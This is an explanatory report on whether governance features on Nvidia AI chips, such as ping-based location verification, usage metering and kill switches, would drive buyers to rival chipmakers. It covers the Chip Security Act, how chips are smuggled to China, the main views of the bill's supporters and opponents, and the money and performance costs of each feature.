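# Whether governance features on Nvidia chips alone would push buyers to rival chipmakers

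## The features, the buyers and the proposals

An AI accelerator, or AI chip, is a processor for training and running AI models. Nvidia, an American company, is the largest seller. Its data-center GPUs (graphics processing units, chips first made for video games) compete with GPUs from AMD, with chips that Google and Amazon design themselves, and, in China, with chips from Huawei. The US government restricts exports of the most capable chips, and since 2025 members of Congress have pressed for a way to check where exported chips end up.

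A governance feature is a function in a chip or its software that lets someone other than the operator check or limit where the chip runs or what it does. If Nvidia's chips have such features and a rival's do not, some buyers may prefer the rival's. People who study the chip trade disagree about how many would.

### Buyers and export controls

The biggest buyers are the hyperscalers, very large cloud companies such as Amazon, Google and Microsoft. They fill their own data centers with chips, rent out much of the capacity, and often design AI chips too, so they are both customers and competitors of Nvidia. Neoclouds are newer cloud companies whose main business is renting out AI chips, such as CoreWeave in the United States and Nebius in the Netherlands. AI developers such as OpenAI and Anthropic use very large numbers of chips, mostly through cloud companies. Governments buy chips for defense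 and research, and increasingly for national computing centers that keep data and control at home. Regulated firms such as banks, insurers and hospitals are also buyers, and they answer to regulators for where their data goes and who can see it.

The company that buys a chip is often not the one that uses it. A German hospital that rents ten GPUs from a neocloud has no contract with Nvidia and may never learn what monitoring software runs on the servers. If it finds out and objects, it can complain to the neocloud or rent elsewhere. The neocloud then has to weigh one tenant's complaint against its other customers' demand for Nvidia chips.

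U.S. export controls are meant to keep adversaries, above all China, from developing and deploying advanced AI. The restrictions change over time. As of December 2026, the government allows exports of Nvidia's H200 to China case by case, but not of Blackwell, which is one generation newer. Smugglers get around the controls. In *Tracking AI Chips* (September 2026), Jacob Feldgoise, Kyle Miller and Hanna Dohmen of CSET, a policy research group at Georgetown University, call it indisputable that AI chips are reaching China and other unauthorized countries, though nobody knows the exact volume.

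Erich Grunewald of the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy described the usual smuggling route in Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground*. A shell company or distributor in Malaysia or another third country imports the chips legally, someone relabels them and ships them to China, and the shell company vanishes. Shipments can range from a handful of GPUs to 10,000. The *Financial Times* found that $1 billion of Nvidia chips reached China in three months after brief stops in Southeast Asian ports, according to the same article. Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, said in 2025 that there was no evidence of any diversion. *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026) reports that in December 2026 he acknowledged to senators that smugglers do get computers containing Nvidia chips into China.

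### What the features do

Location verification means checking where a chip is. Satellite positioning works poorly for this because GPS signals are easy to fake and too weak to get through data-center walls. CSET's researchers judge a timing-based method, backed up by physical inspections, to be the most robust and feasible.

In ping-based location verification, a trusted server at a known location sends the chip a message. The chip signs its reply with a cryptographic key to prove its identity, and the server measures how long the exchange took. Light in optical fiber travels about 200 km per millisecond. If the reply comes back after 10 milliseconds, the signal has traveled at most 2,000 km out and back, so the chip is within about 1,000 km of the server.

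Suppose the server is in Singapore and the chip's owner has declared a data center in Malaysia. Hainan, the nearest Chinese province, is almost 2,000 km from Singapore, so a 10-millisecond reply rules China out. A chip in Shenzhen, roughly 2,600 km away, could not answer over fiber in less than 26 milliseconds, however good its connection. (Radio links through the air carry signals about half again as fast as fiber, so a cautious operator would allow 1,500 km for the 10-millisecond reply. That still excludes Hainan.)

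Congestion, an indirect cable route or the time the chip needs to compute its signature can slow a reply down, but none of these can speed it up. A fast reply is therefore good evidence that the chip is nearby, provided nobody has copied the key out of it. A slow reply might mean smuggling or just a poor connection, so someone has to go and look. For this reason, CSET's researchers expect such a system to generate leads for investigators and warn that its shortcomings have received too little attention.

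A location report that the chip cryptographically signs is usually called location attestation. Whether or not the report is signed, the server gets the chip's rough region but not its street address or the data on it.

Usage metering records how much computation a chip performs, but not necessarily what it computes. Workload verification checks what kind of task the chip is running, such as training a large model. A kill switch lets an outside party disable the chip remotely. Geofencing stops a chip from working outside an approved area.

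If a bank in Frankfurt were training a fraud-detection model on its own GPUs, pings would show that the chips were somewhere in central Europe. Metering would show that they ran near full capacity for six weeks, from which an outsider might guess the project's size. Workload verification would show that the bank was training a model rather than just running one. A kill switch would reveal nothing about the bank, but whoever held it could stop the training partway through. A bank that didn't mind the pings could still reasonably refuse the kill switch.

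Public debate tends to conflate these features. In 2025, after Chinese authorities questioned the security of Nvidia's chips, the company stated that its products contain no kill switches or backdoors. The location-tracking bill then before Congress had apparently added to those worries, but as Transformer pointed out, timing-based location checks need neither a kill switch nor a backdoor.

### How a feature reaches the buyer

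Customers can opt in to Fleet Intelligence, Nvidia's software service for monitoring the health, integrity and location of data-center GPUs. Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Rep. Foster Chip-Tracking Mandates Were Feasible, Report Says* (2026) recounts that Nvidia announced it in December 2025 as a tool for customers to use on their own fleets. Buyers who dislike it can leave it off, so it gives hardly anyone a reason to change supplier.

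Nvidia can also require a feature by contract. On November 30, 2026, it announced that it would do this with Fleet Intelligence for neocloud customers outside the United States. If those customers refuse the software, they now have to buy from someone else.

A law can also require the feature of every chipmaker. A neocloud that switched from Nvidia to AMD would then face the same rule. Only optional and contractual features can be unilateral, meaning that they apply to Nvidia's chips but not to its competitors'. A US law applies only within US jurisdiction, though, and a Chinese company selling a Chinese chip in Southeast Asia may have little reason to obey it. A general law therefore leaves buyers with fewer alternative suppliers, but still some.

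### The Chip Security Act

The main attempt at a general law is the Chip Security Act, which Senator Tom Cotton and a bipartisan group of House members introduced in May 2025. Its later versions are looser than the common description of it as a bill to put trackers in chips. In June 2026 Representative Bill Huizenga of Michigan, one of the sponsors, offered a full version as an amendment to the House's annual defense bill. Huizenga's *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* (2026) is the best guide to the Act as it stood that summer.

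It covers high-performance chips, and computers containing them, in the categories the Commerce Department already uses for AI export controls, along with "functionally equivalent or substantially similar" items. The definition names no company. It leaves out chips not designed or marketed for data centers, ordinary central processors, and network switches. It also leaves out chips inside the United States, because the duty applies only when a chip goes to a foreign country or changes hands within one.

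Within a year of enactment, the Secretary of Commerce would have to require that each such chip have a "chip security mechanism" good enough to verify whether anyone has illegally diverted it to a country under a US arms embargo, or to any other country the Secretary names. Several things would qualify:

- periodic on-site audits or inventories at the approved destination
- periodic attestations that all the chips are accounted for, from a company with its headquarters in the US, its subsidiary, or another entity that the Secretary finds reliable
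- ping-based location verification, using secure software or firmware
- any other method that the Secretary judges able to show, with significant confidence, that the chip has not gone astray

In-person inspections could satisfy this requirement, so the Act might pass and take full effect without adding a new governance feature to any chip, depending on what Commerce chooses.

The choice would also differ between buyers. Microsoft could attest to the chips in its own Dutch data center if it could certify continuous and secure control over them. A Dutch neocloud would first have to persuade the Secretary that it was reliable, or else accept audits or pings. The amendment expressly lets the Secretary set different requirements for different regions and different parties, and it instructs Commerce to work out how the rules would apply in countries with data-localization or privacy laws.

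The named mechanisms do not include usage metering or workload verification. FDD Action's *Action Alert* (2026), from an advocacy group that supports the bill, described a clause in the March 2026 version as ensuring that required mechanisms do not affect how chips function. The June text is weaker than that description. It says that nothing in the section directs the Secretary to require mechanisms that may hinder a chip's functionality, "such as a kill switch or geofencing mechanism", or to mandate location verification that needs physical changes to hardware. This limits only what this law would require. Foreign governments might not be fully reassured, because the text does not forbid Nvidia from building a kill switch and leaves the government's other export-control powers unchanged.

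Commerce would gain some powers that a wary buyer would notice. The Secretary could keep a record of each exported chip's location and current end user, and could compel companies in the supply chain to provide that information. Commerce would study stronger mechanisms two years after enactment and annually for three years after that, and could later require them.

Successive drafts of the bill have loosened several requirements and extended deadlines. The June text allows a year for the first requirement, up from 180 days in the original. An August 2025 version (U.S. House of Representatives, 2025) required a mechanism "that permits location verification", but the June text requires only verification of diversion. In *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, Rehman (2026) compared the first version with the one that the House Foreign Affairs Committee approved in March 2026. She found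 that the first said Commerce "shall" require stronger mechanisms, while the March version said it "may", and that in the worst case these mechanisms might not arrive until about four years after enactment. Rehman has no legal training, but the wording she quotes supports her reading. The March version still obliged Commerce to make companies report chips whose location they could not confirm, but the June text made that optional for Commerce too.

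The drafters clearly considered that buyers might go elsewhere. The June text requires Commerce to assess every year how foreign AI chips compare with American ones, and it lets the Secretary waive any requirement. To do so, the Secretary must find that the mechanisms put an undue burden on US competitiveness, that they are inconsistent with national security, and that other export-control powers have failed to deal with a sufficient volume of foreign chips outside the rules. Congress would get 30 days' notice and a detailed quantitative analysis. A modest loss of sales would probably not meet these demanding conditions.

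A news item reproduced on July 15, 2026 on the Office of Senator Jim Banks' *Tech* (2026) page reported that the Act would go into the manager's amendment to the Senate's defense authorization bill, along with two other measures on chip exports to China. On December 3, Senate Banking Committee chair Tim Scott endorsed adding the measures to the final bill. Faisal reported the next day that this was the last approval the plan needed, because House and Senate leaders had already agreed. As of December 4, 2026, congressional leaders had not yet released the text, and the Act was not law. Enactment looks likely, because Congress has passed a defense authorization every year for more than half a century, but the final wording may still differ from the June version.

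### What counts as leaving Nvidia

The question is how many buyers, and which kinds, would move orders from Nvidia because of the features, and which chipmakers they would choose. An order counts as moved if the buyer would have placed it with Nvidia had the features not existed. Google's orders would not count if it installed more of its own chips because they were cheaper. Nor would those of a Chinese company that turned to Huawei because US law bars it from buying Blackwell.

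Counting the customers who leave Nvidia could mislead, since one hyperscaler may order more chips in a quarter than a hundred hospitals and a dozen ministries do in a year. The count also leaves out which chipmaker they switch to. If a neocloud switches to AMD, Nvidia loses a sale, but the chips still come from an American company and a later US law could cover them. Such a law probably couldn't cover chips bought from Huawei, so for export control, a few switches to Huawei could matter more than a larger number to AMD.

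## The main views and who holds them

Most of the published argument about how buyers would react comes from the debate over the Chip Security Act, and most of the people making it supported or opposed the bill. They were arguing about a rule for every maker of advanced chips under US jurisdiction, so only some of their claims apply to features on Nvidia's chips alone. If location checks are cheap and harmless, they remain so when only one company uses them. But a customer who has lost faith in American chips in general has no reason to leave Nvidia for AMD.

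### Buyers would barely notice

The fullest case for this view comes from the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, which wants the Chip Security Act passed. It is the advocacy arm of the Center for AI Safety, an American nonprofit that works on catastrophic risks from AI. Its paper *The Chip Security Act*, a reply to the bill's critics, uses ping-based verification as its main example. The operator installs a software update, and the check then runs separately from the customer's work, much as temperature monitoring does. It has no access to the model, the data or the computation, and it can't slow the chip or switch it off. A GPU moved to a forbidden country would go on training as before, and only its location report would change.

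The Action Fund then compares that location report with what data centers already record. Operators log each GPU's power draw and temperature, and Nvidia promotes its monitoring tools to them. Power readings, like usage metering, can reveal when a training run began and ended, while a report that a chip is within about 50 miles of where it should be does not. The Action Fund concludes that customers who accept the monitoring have little reason to mind the location check.

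That is right about how much each kind of data reveals, but it leaves out who receives the data. An operator can keep its own power logs in the building, but a location report has to go to someone outside because its purpose is to check on the operator.

The Action Fund replies that the outsider would be a company, which would hold the location data and alert the authorities only if it had credible evidence of diversion or tampering, and that no agency would have a live feed. This is less reassuring under the June 2026 text, which would let Commerce keep a record of each exported chip's location and current user. The Action Fund also overstates the protection against kill switches when it claims that the Act "explicitly forbids" them, because the Act only says that it does not require them.

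Some buyers keep their chips off the internet, where pings can't reach them. The Action Fund points out that they could use the bill's other options, such as audits. That answers the complaint that offline sites couldn't comply, but it doesn't show that they would barely notice the requirement. Sites that stay offline for secrecy may well mind an audit more than online sites mind a ping. Jacob Feldgoise of CSET told Tavenner in *Should We Track AI Chips?* (2026) that, of the five categories of method he and his colleagues had reviewed, only physical inspections and pings were verifiable, accurate, secure and repeatable enough. If Commerce applied the same standard, offline buyers would have to let inspectors in.

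Supporters also differ on how precise the checks would be. Autumn Dorsey, a former policy analyst at the Heritage Foundation, a conservative policy institute, expects them to identify the country a chip is in, rather than place it within 50 miles (80 km). Placing a chip that precisely with one server would require a reply in about 0.8 milliseconds, so the server would need to be in roughly the same metropolitan area. Otherwise the verifier needs several servers, each giving a circle that contains the chip, and has to find where the circles overlap. A country-level check takes less equipment and reveals less to the verifier, so a wary customer would find it easier to accept.

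Dorsey (2026), in *The AI Arms Race Has a Tracking Problem*, argues that a timing check can confirm a chip's location without sending any other data or changing the hardware. She notes that Nvidia already offers customers an opt-in location service, but that there is no standard requirement to use one. However, the customers who turned on the service are the ones who didn't mind it, so we can't infer from their choice how everyone else would react to a requirement.

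*The Chip Security Act* (2026), a paper GeoComply published with an advocacy group called the American Security Fund, describes a well-designed timing check as "non-intrusive". GeoComply sells location checks to companies such as Amazon Prime Video and the betting firm FanDuel. The company points to a precedent in finance, where the US Treasury already requires online services, from banks to cryptocurrency exchanges, to know where their users are so that they don't serve people in sanctioned countries. Authorities have fined financial institutions billions of dollars for serving such people.

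The precedent suggests that businesses can run location checks on a huge scale and keep their customers. But the Treasury's rule applies across the industry, so a customer who dislikes the check gains little by changing banks. The precedent is therefore a good analogy for the Chip Security Act but a poor one for a feature that only Nvidia requires, since a customer could go to AMD to avoid it.

This view also assumes that buyers would give up a lot by leaving Nvidia, which its supporters treat as obvious. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund's *Why America Needs the Chip Security Act* calls the Chinese alternatives inferior without elaborating. Opponents mostly agree that the Chinese chips are worse but doubt that quality alone would keep buyers with Nvidia.

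### Governments and privacy-sensitive customers would leave

One view is that customers might leave Nvidia even if the governance features were harmless, because they would act on their beliefs about the features. The Information Technology Industry Council (ITI), a trade association with 80 member companies, has made this case most often. Its members include chipmakers, AI developers and cloud companies, all of which want to sell abroad with as few conditions as possible.

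In a letter to congressional leaders in September 2025, ITI (2025) predicted that the bill would let Chinese chipmakers market their products as "tracking-free". It said US partners and allies would then have to choose between higher-performance American chips and Chinese ones that they "may perceive" as more secure and private. Mike Flynn, a senior vice president at ITI, repeated the argument shortly before the House committee vote in March 2026, in DQIndia's *The Unintended Consequence of the Chip Security Act*. He wrote that a tracking mandate would create the impression that the US government was deepening its control over American AI technology. He added that the latest draft raised the possibility of "workload verification methods", and argued that even alluding to reports on what customers run would worsen their privacy and security worries.

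Flynn calls allies' existing concerns about American technology "unfounded". This makes his argument harder to refute, because explaining how little a ping reveals may not reassure a customer whose real worry is the US government. But ITI also concedes that the American chips are better, so it has to show that a good number of buyers would give up performance to avoid an imaginary risk, and it offers little evidence of this. The letter refers to "strong indications" that US companies would become less competitive but doesn't identify any, and neither the letter nor the March piece names a customer who would switch. Flynn's examples of distrust are countries that are replacing American software with open-source alternatives or banning some of it from government use, but a ministry can probably replace an office program far more easily than a cluster of GPUs.

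ITI was right that Chinese commentators would use the issue. In August 2025, three months after the bill's introduction, the Chinese state broadcaster CGTN (2025) published a commentary on whether such measures were legitimate security policy or state overreach, and warned that attackers could exploit the tracking mechanisms. No law yet required any chip to report anything. Rivals can evidently use a proposal alone to cast doubt on American chips, so keeping the feature off Nvidia's chips might not stop them.

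*The Architecture of AI Leadership*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington policy research group, makes a broader version of the argument. CSIS sells neither chips nor tracking services, so it lacks the direct commercial stake that ITI's members have. The paper argues that American chips dominate partly because foreign customers trust them as neutral infrastructure, and that enforcement features could damage that trust by making the chips look like instruments of US regulation abroad. According to CSIS, US chipmakers worry less about the technical cost of the features than about how customers would react in markets that care about sovereignty. The paper cites three cases in which outside control, or the suspicion of it, put customers off: the Clipper encryption chip of the 1990s, the F-35 fighter jet and Nvidia's H20.

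CSIS and ITI disagree about who would gain. ITI warns almost entirely about China. CSIS also expects openings for companies in France, Germany, the Netherlands and Israel, whose products might appeal to buyers because they raise fewer political concerns, even if they weren't technically superior. Of the two, only CSIS describes an alternative for a European government that distrusts both Washington and Beijing, but it names no European or Israeli chip that could replace an Nvidia data-center GPU.

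The Semiconductor Industry Association (SIA) represents American chip companies, including both Nvidia and AMD. Its president, John Neuffer, opposed mandates for "new, untested, and potentially infeasible on-chip mechanisms" in a March 2026 statement, reproduced in full in DQIndia's *Semiconductor Industry Association statement on Chip Security Act*. He added that rushing to legislate costly and unproven features risked undermining global trust in American chips. The statement doesn't discuss whether customers might switch from one SIA member to another, a question the association has no obvious reason to raise.

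The claim about feasibility has not held up well. Representative Bill Foster, a Democratic cosponsor of the bill, told *MIT Technology Review* in November 2026 that Nvidia's representatives had reacted to the tracking measures with "yeah, of course we can do this". Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) reports that the representatives put nothing in writing and that Nvidia didn't respond to requests for comment. By then Nvidia had been offering its own location service for months. The warning about trust doesn't depend on feasibility, though, because a feature that works can still put customers off.

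TechNet, a technology trade group that also opposes the bill, argues that it could have unintended consequences for data sovereignty, meaning a country's control over data within its borders. Another opponent, the Center for Cybersecurity Policy, predicts in *Congress' Proposed Chip Security Act Threatens to Create New Cyber Vulnerabilities* that security mechanisms would need additional components, power and processing. It argues that the lost performance, together with privacy and sovereignty concerns, could turn countries toward other suppliers, including Chinese ones. The predicted performance loss conflicts with the Action Fund's account of a software update that does not affect performance. The two groups may be describing different mechanisms, since the bill left room for stronger ones later.

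In August 2025, Nvidia's chief security officer, David Reber Jr., denied that the company's chips contain kill switches or backdoors. In a post on Nvidia's blog, *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware*, he argued that a built-in kill switch would be a permanent flaw beyond the user's control and a gift to hackers. He compared it to a car dealership keeping a remote control for the customer's parking brake. He wrote that such controls would "fracture trust in U.S. technology".

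Reber's post opposes kill switches and backdoors, though people often cite it as an argument against location checks. He defends diagnostics and performance monitoring if they run with the user's knowledge and consent, and writes that "optional software features, controlled by the user, are not hardware backdoors". The Action Fund quotes that line against Nvidia to support ping-based checks. Transformer explained that Nvidia might still resist these checks because fear of tracking hurts it commercially in the same way as fear of backdoors, by making overseas customers trust it less. Nvidia sells to nearly everyone, so it has more to lose from this distrust than any other chipmaker.

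Together, these opponents describe how a buyer might reason. Suppose an Indonesian ministry is planning a national computing center with 5,000 GPUs that it expects to run for five years. It learns that the chips must report their location to an American company and takes this as a sign that the US government has some control over the chips.

The ministry then asks what Washington might require in the third year. Export Compliance Daily's *Nvidia Opposes Potential 'Kill Switch' Feature in Exported Chips* mentions technology policy experts who feared that location tracking could lead to more intrusive controls. Their fear had some basis, because every version of the bill allowed Commerce to require stronger mechanisms later. CSIS's account of the original version mentions throttling a chip's performance as one possibility.

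Finally, the ministry looks for a supplier it believes is out of Washington's reach. AMD doesn't qualify because, like Nvidia, it is American. If each of these steps holds, the ministry goes to a Chinese supplier or, if CSIS is right, perhaps to a European one.

One of the supporters' best points is that location checks need only a software update, but this also feeds the fear of expansion, because a suspicious ministry can reply that a later update could extend the checks. A good answer is that Nvidia writes the firmware and drivers for its GPUs whether or not they report their location, so the ministry was always exposed to a hostile update. A location check does little to increase that exposure, but it does draw attention to it.

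The weakest step in the argument made by the bill's opponents seems to be the last, where they tend to assume that governments that complain about American control will stop buying Nvidia chips. A government that fears American control over its computing center may not be comfortable with Chinese control either, and it can complain loudly about Washington and still buy Nvidia.

### The effect depends on who imposes the feature and what buyers get for it

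ITI's argument contains the start of a third view. In *Written Testimony of Mike Flynn*, Flynn (2026) told the Senate Banking Committee in June that companies have "valid commercial reasons" to verify location in certain situations. He objected to a government mandate because of the impression it would create. As evidence that such impressions matter, he cited a European Union proposal to assess dependence on foreign cloud services, which he attributed to fears of an American kill switch.

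On this reasoning, the same software could alarm customers if Congress required it and reassure them if Nvidia offered it as an option. CSIS similarly recommends voluntary verification, in which firms that prove themselves trustworthy get American technology on streamlined terms. The position also suits ITI's members, who could sell location services to customers who want them without imposing them on anyone else.

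Nvidia's requirement that foreign neoclouds run Fleet Intelligence falls between the two cases. No law requires it, so ITI's objection to government mandates doesn't strictly apply. But Reber's test of acceptable software was whether the user controls it and consents to it, and these customers now consent only by accepting a condition of purchase. Martin reported in *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling* (2026) that Nvidia, on the day it announced the requirement, also said it would implement the Commerce Department's new rules on remote access to GPU servers worldwide.

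Three days later, Huang (2026) told the Senate Banking Committee in *Statement of Jensen Huang* that Nvidia had deployed Fleet Intelligence to help detect and prevent chip smuggling. Foreign customers can read that testimony, and they may then find it hard to keep seeing the software as a maintenance tool unconnected to the US government.

Buyers might accept even a compulsory check if it helped them get chips, and supporters of the bill say it would. Six companies that specialize in tracking shipments of sensitive technology made this argument to congressional leaders in June 2026. They predicted faster export approvals, larger deals, access to new markets and higher sales, according to NBC News' *Bill that would mandate AI chip location tracking gains industry support*. The signatories included GeoComply, Multibeam and Fortaegis, and NBC News noted that these companies would probably benefit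 from the requirements. Kip Levin, GeoComply's chief executive, said that verification "gives legitimate buyers a way to prove compliance".

Location checks could plausibly speed up export approvals. If a Malaysian neocloud orders 8,000 GPUs and the US official reviewing the order can't tell whether the chips will stay in Malaysia, the official has reason to delay or refuse it. If the chips answer pings every day, the official can approve the order knowing that a missing batch would soon come to light, and an honest neocloud gets its chips months earlier. The Action Fund argues that without verification, the US must either restrict exports to whole regions, which pushes them toward Chinese chips, or sell freely and tolerate smuggling.

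Whether buyers would see this benefit depends more on the government than on the chips. A tracking company can't promise that Commerce will approve anything faster. According to CSIS, the original bill let the Secretary of Commerce recommend changes to export rules based on how well companies complied, but it didn't guarantee faster approval. Knowing a chip's location also addresses only some of officials' concerns. CSIS cites critics who point out that a chip in Singapore might serve an American university or a Chinese military contractor, and a location ping can't be used to determine which.

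Only some buyers would benefit from a feature that proves where their chips are. A neocloud in a country that Washington associates with smuggling, such as Malaysia, could gain a lot from it. A buyer that already gets its chips without delay, perhaps one in Germany, would gain nothing, and the feature could drive it away if it also worries about American control.

The tracking companies were writing about a general law, but their argument also implies that location verification could give buyers a reason to choose Nvidia if only Nvidia had it. If Commerce gave Nvidia's checks credit in its licensing decisions and AMD had nothing equivalent, the Malaysian neocloud would get its Nvidia chips sooner.

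### Where the views part

Most buyers will compare the cost of the feature with the cost of switching. Suppose, using invented figures, that a neocloud is about to spend $100 million on Nvidia chips, and that a rival's chips would cost $125 million for the same work, plus $5 million to rewrite software. Switching would cost the neocloud an extra $30 million. It would stay with Nvidia if two engineers could install the location software in a month and there were no other costs, but it would switch if the software, though cheap to install, drove away tenants who would have brought in $40 million of profit.

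Both camps could accept that arithmetic. They disagree about what to put into it, and about whether some buyers would do it at all:

- The burden of the feature. Supporters count a software update and a rough location report. Opponents also count security risks and the fear of what later versions might do.
- The cost of leaving Nvidia. Both sides think that American chips perform better than Chinese ones. Supporters expect this to decide the matter for nearly everyone, while ITI and CSIS think that some customers would accept worse chips from a supplier they considered more neutral.
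- The availability of a rival without the feature. A buyer who objects only to Fleet Intelligence could consider AMD. One who objects to American control needs a foreign supplier, and Transformer judged in 2025 that Chinese chipmakers were still far behind in quality and scale.
- The number of buyers who object at any price. If a defense ministry's rules forbid equipment that reports to a foreign company, no discount or performance lead will change its answer. A few such buyers would make little difference to Nvidia, but many large ones would. ITI's letter and the SIA's statement don't estimate how many there are, and neither does the Action Fund.

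## What the features would cost a buyer

A governance feature can cost a buyer money, reduce performance, reveal information to outsiders, and raise the risk of later restrictions. Location checks cost little and reduce performance only slightly, but it is harder to put a price on the disclosure and the risk of later restrictions.

### Money

*Location Verification for AI Chips*, a 2024 paper from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), gives the lowest cost estimate for ping-based location verification, at less than $1 million to set up and maintain a software-only system for several years. The paper estimates that the system would need several dozen servers at most, each costing $1,500 to $3,000 to set up and $2,000 to $6,500 a year to run. It describes these figures as extremely tentative, but they are consistent with the total, since three dozen servers would cost at most $810,000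 over three years.

CSIS gives much higher figures of 100 to 500 servers, costing $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year, plus a firmware update for under $1 million. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (Avellar and Grunewald, 2026) gives the same ranges but credits them to the 2024 IAPS paper, whose own total is far lower. The matching figures are therefore probably not independent estimates.

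The number of servers depends mainly on how precisely the verifier wants to locate a chip. IAPS wanted only to show that a chip is not in a restricted country. A few servers could do this for all of Western Europe, but East Asia would need roughly one per major city because China is so close. An unsigned design paper, also titled *Location Verification for AI Chips*, cites research that located machines to within about 100 km using 80 servers in Europe and 450 in the United States. That precision worldwide would take hundreds of servers.

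The CSIS range also works out to a higher cost per server, at $25,000 per year, about four to twelve times the IAPS running cost. IAPS priced ordinary off-the-shelf machines with data-center fees and maintenance. A server whose readings might start a criminal investigation could need better physical security and more staff, which might explain some of the gap.

The CSET study of September 2026 calls the cost of location verification "feasible but non-trivial". The system it recommends includes physical inspections to follow up suspicious readings, which the server estimates leave out. The researchers simulated more than 10 million scenarios, modeling the cost of each method and the number of diverted chips it would find. According to Tavenner, inspections did not find more diverted chips per dollar than pings in any scenario. That result helps a government choose between methods, but it doesn't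 show how much the chosen method would add to the price a buyer pays for a chip.

For a rough estimate, suppose that each chip stays in service for five years, that Nvidia passes the whole cost on to buyers equally, and that a chip costs $25,000. Epoch AI's *Topic Overview* (2026) puts the price of AI chips in the tens of thousands of dollars. The cost per chip depends most on how many chips it is spread across. Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026) gives a low figure of 100,000. A million may be closer for a system covering all exports, since Tavenner cites an estimate that smugglers took over 450,000 advanced chips into China in 2024 and 2025 alone.

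| Estimate | Five-year total | Per chip, 100,000 chips | Per chip, 1 million chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| IAPS, upper limit | $1 million | $10 (0.04% of price) | $1 (0.004%) |
| CSIS, low end | $13.5 million | $135 (0.5%) | $13.50 (0.05%) |
| CSIS, high end | $63.5 million | $635 (2.5%) | $63.50 (0.25%) |

The IAPS row uses five years for "several years", and the CSIS rows include $1 million for firmware. The worst case adds only 2.5% to the price, and the more realistic cases add well under 1%. Nvidia could also absorb the cost, which Avellar and Grunewald describe as low relative to the major chipmakers' profit margins.

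Trade associations, including the SIA and TechNet, nevertheless called the bill's tracking requirements "burdensome" in a July 2025 letter that Transformer reported. Servers and firmware can't be much of that burden. CSIS also lists export-specific compliance processes, audits, incident response plans, and coordination between lawyers, engineers and sales staff. Most of that would fall on the chipmaker, but buyers would have some work of their own. According to the unsigned design paper, chip owners would have to change their network settings because firewalls normally block the pings.

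These fixed costs add proportionally more to a small buyer's bill. If a security and legal review costs $40,000 (an invented figure), it adds 2.5% for a hospital that buys 64 GPUs for $1.6 million, but 0.02% for a neocloud that spends $200 million on 8,000 GPUs.

False alarms could be a bigger burden on buyers than the servers. Internet traffic often takes indirect routes. IAPS found that a round trip between Seoul and Shanghai took 356 milliseconds on average, slightly longer than one between Seoul and Bratislava, which is about nine times as far away. If the verifier guards against very fast radio or satellite links by assuming that signals travel at the speed of light in a vacuum, IAPS suggests that chips that are where the buyer says they are might fail the test more than half the time. Repeating the measurements over hours or days would remove some of these failures, but a buyer with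 a poor connection could still have to explain to inspectors why its chips seem to be somewhere else.

### Performance

A location check takes almost none of a chip's time. In the unsigned design paper, each server sends about 20 pings in a row and keeps the fastest reply. If ten servers did this once a day, and the chip stopped all other work for 10 milliseconds to answer each ping, it would lose two seconds a day, or about 0.002% of its time. The real loss should be smaller, because the server's ordinary processor handles most of the exchange and Nvidia's GPUs have a separate processor for cryptography.

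CSIS warns that chip-level controls could add "power, thermal, or latency burdens". That seems wrong for pings, but it could be right for continuous metering, depending on the design.

The cheapest kind of meter uses hardware that buyers already own. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) explains that Nvidia's H100 already has counters for arithmetic operations, memory accesses, power draw and traffic with other chips. Software could read these counters regularly and send the totals to an outsider. But chipmakers designed the counters for debugging, so an owner could probably tamper with them.

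Tamper-resistant meters would need new chips. One proposal spreads 10,000 small security blocks across the chip, each holding a usage allowance that shrinks with every authorized computation. Each block would need fewer than 40,000 transistors, so together they would use less than 0.5% of the 80 billion on an H100. The meter would also work as a kill switch, because each block can shut off some of the chip's essential circuits if it lacks a valid license.

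Another proposal adds a separate "guarantee processor" inside a tamper-proof enclosure. Everything entering or leaving the AI chip would pass through this processor, which would monitor every instruction and data transfer. Ansari found no published work on how much this would slow the chip, but the slowdown may be large if the processor can't keep up with the traffic.

Some forms of workload verification would also burden buyers more than others. A simple version uses a classifier, a program that sorts jobs into types based on their power use, network traffic, processor activity and memory traffic. Ansari cites classifiers that identified AI training with 95% accuracy across ten model architectures. They use readings that a data center can already collect, so they need not slow the chips. But nobody has systematically tested them against customers who disguise their work. A stronger, more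 burdensome version would require the chip to produce evidence about the job that the chip's owner couldn't fake.

The closest performance data come from confidential computing, a mode in which the GPU encrypts data sent to and from the server's main processor and signs a statement of what software it is running. In a 2024 benchmark, *Confidential Computing on NVIDIA Hopper GPUs*, Zhu and colleagues ran language models on H100-generation GPUs with this mode on and off. The mode slowed most typical queries by less than 7% and had almost no effect on the speed of the largest models and longest inputs. Most of the slowdown came from moving data between the two processors, and hardly any from the calculations.

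These results suggest that a GPU can encrypt its traffic and prove which software it is running with only a modest loss of performance. They are weaker evidence about metering, because inspecting every instruction is a different task from encrypting a connection. Zhu and colleagues tested models answering queries, so their results may not hold for training, which moves data in other patterns when spread over thousands of GPUs. Still, a buyer would notice a 7% loss. On 8,000 GPUs, it is equivalent to leaving 560 chips idle, which would cost $14 million at $25,000 each.

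### What an outsider would learn

A single location report reveals little, because the approximate locations of most commercial data centers are already known. IAPS puts the accuracy of timing methods at about 10 km to 1,000 km, depending on the method and the servers, and Voltgrid News reports that CSET puts it at about 20 miles (32 km) at best.

Location reports reveal more when millions of them are combined. If every chip has an identity and an owner on record, whoever holds the records can count how many chips a company has in each region. IAPS suggests that regulators could use this to find large clusters, infer that someone might be training a model there, and roughly estimate its size. The records also show which chips are responding. CSIS points out that hyperscalers rarely run all their chips at once, so a chip that doesn't respond hasn't necessarily gone missing. But if 6,000 of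 a company's 10,000 chips respond in March and 9,500 respond in June, an outsider can guess that business has picked up. Location records can therefore provide a rough measure of usage, which supporters of location checks tend to overlook.

A real usage meter would show much more. For example, it could show that a neocloud's GPUs were running at 45% of capacity while its managers were telling investors that demand was strong. The neocloud's supplier could use that number in negotiations over the next order, and a lender or rival that obtained it could use it too.

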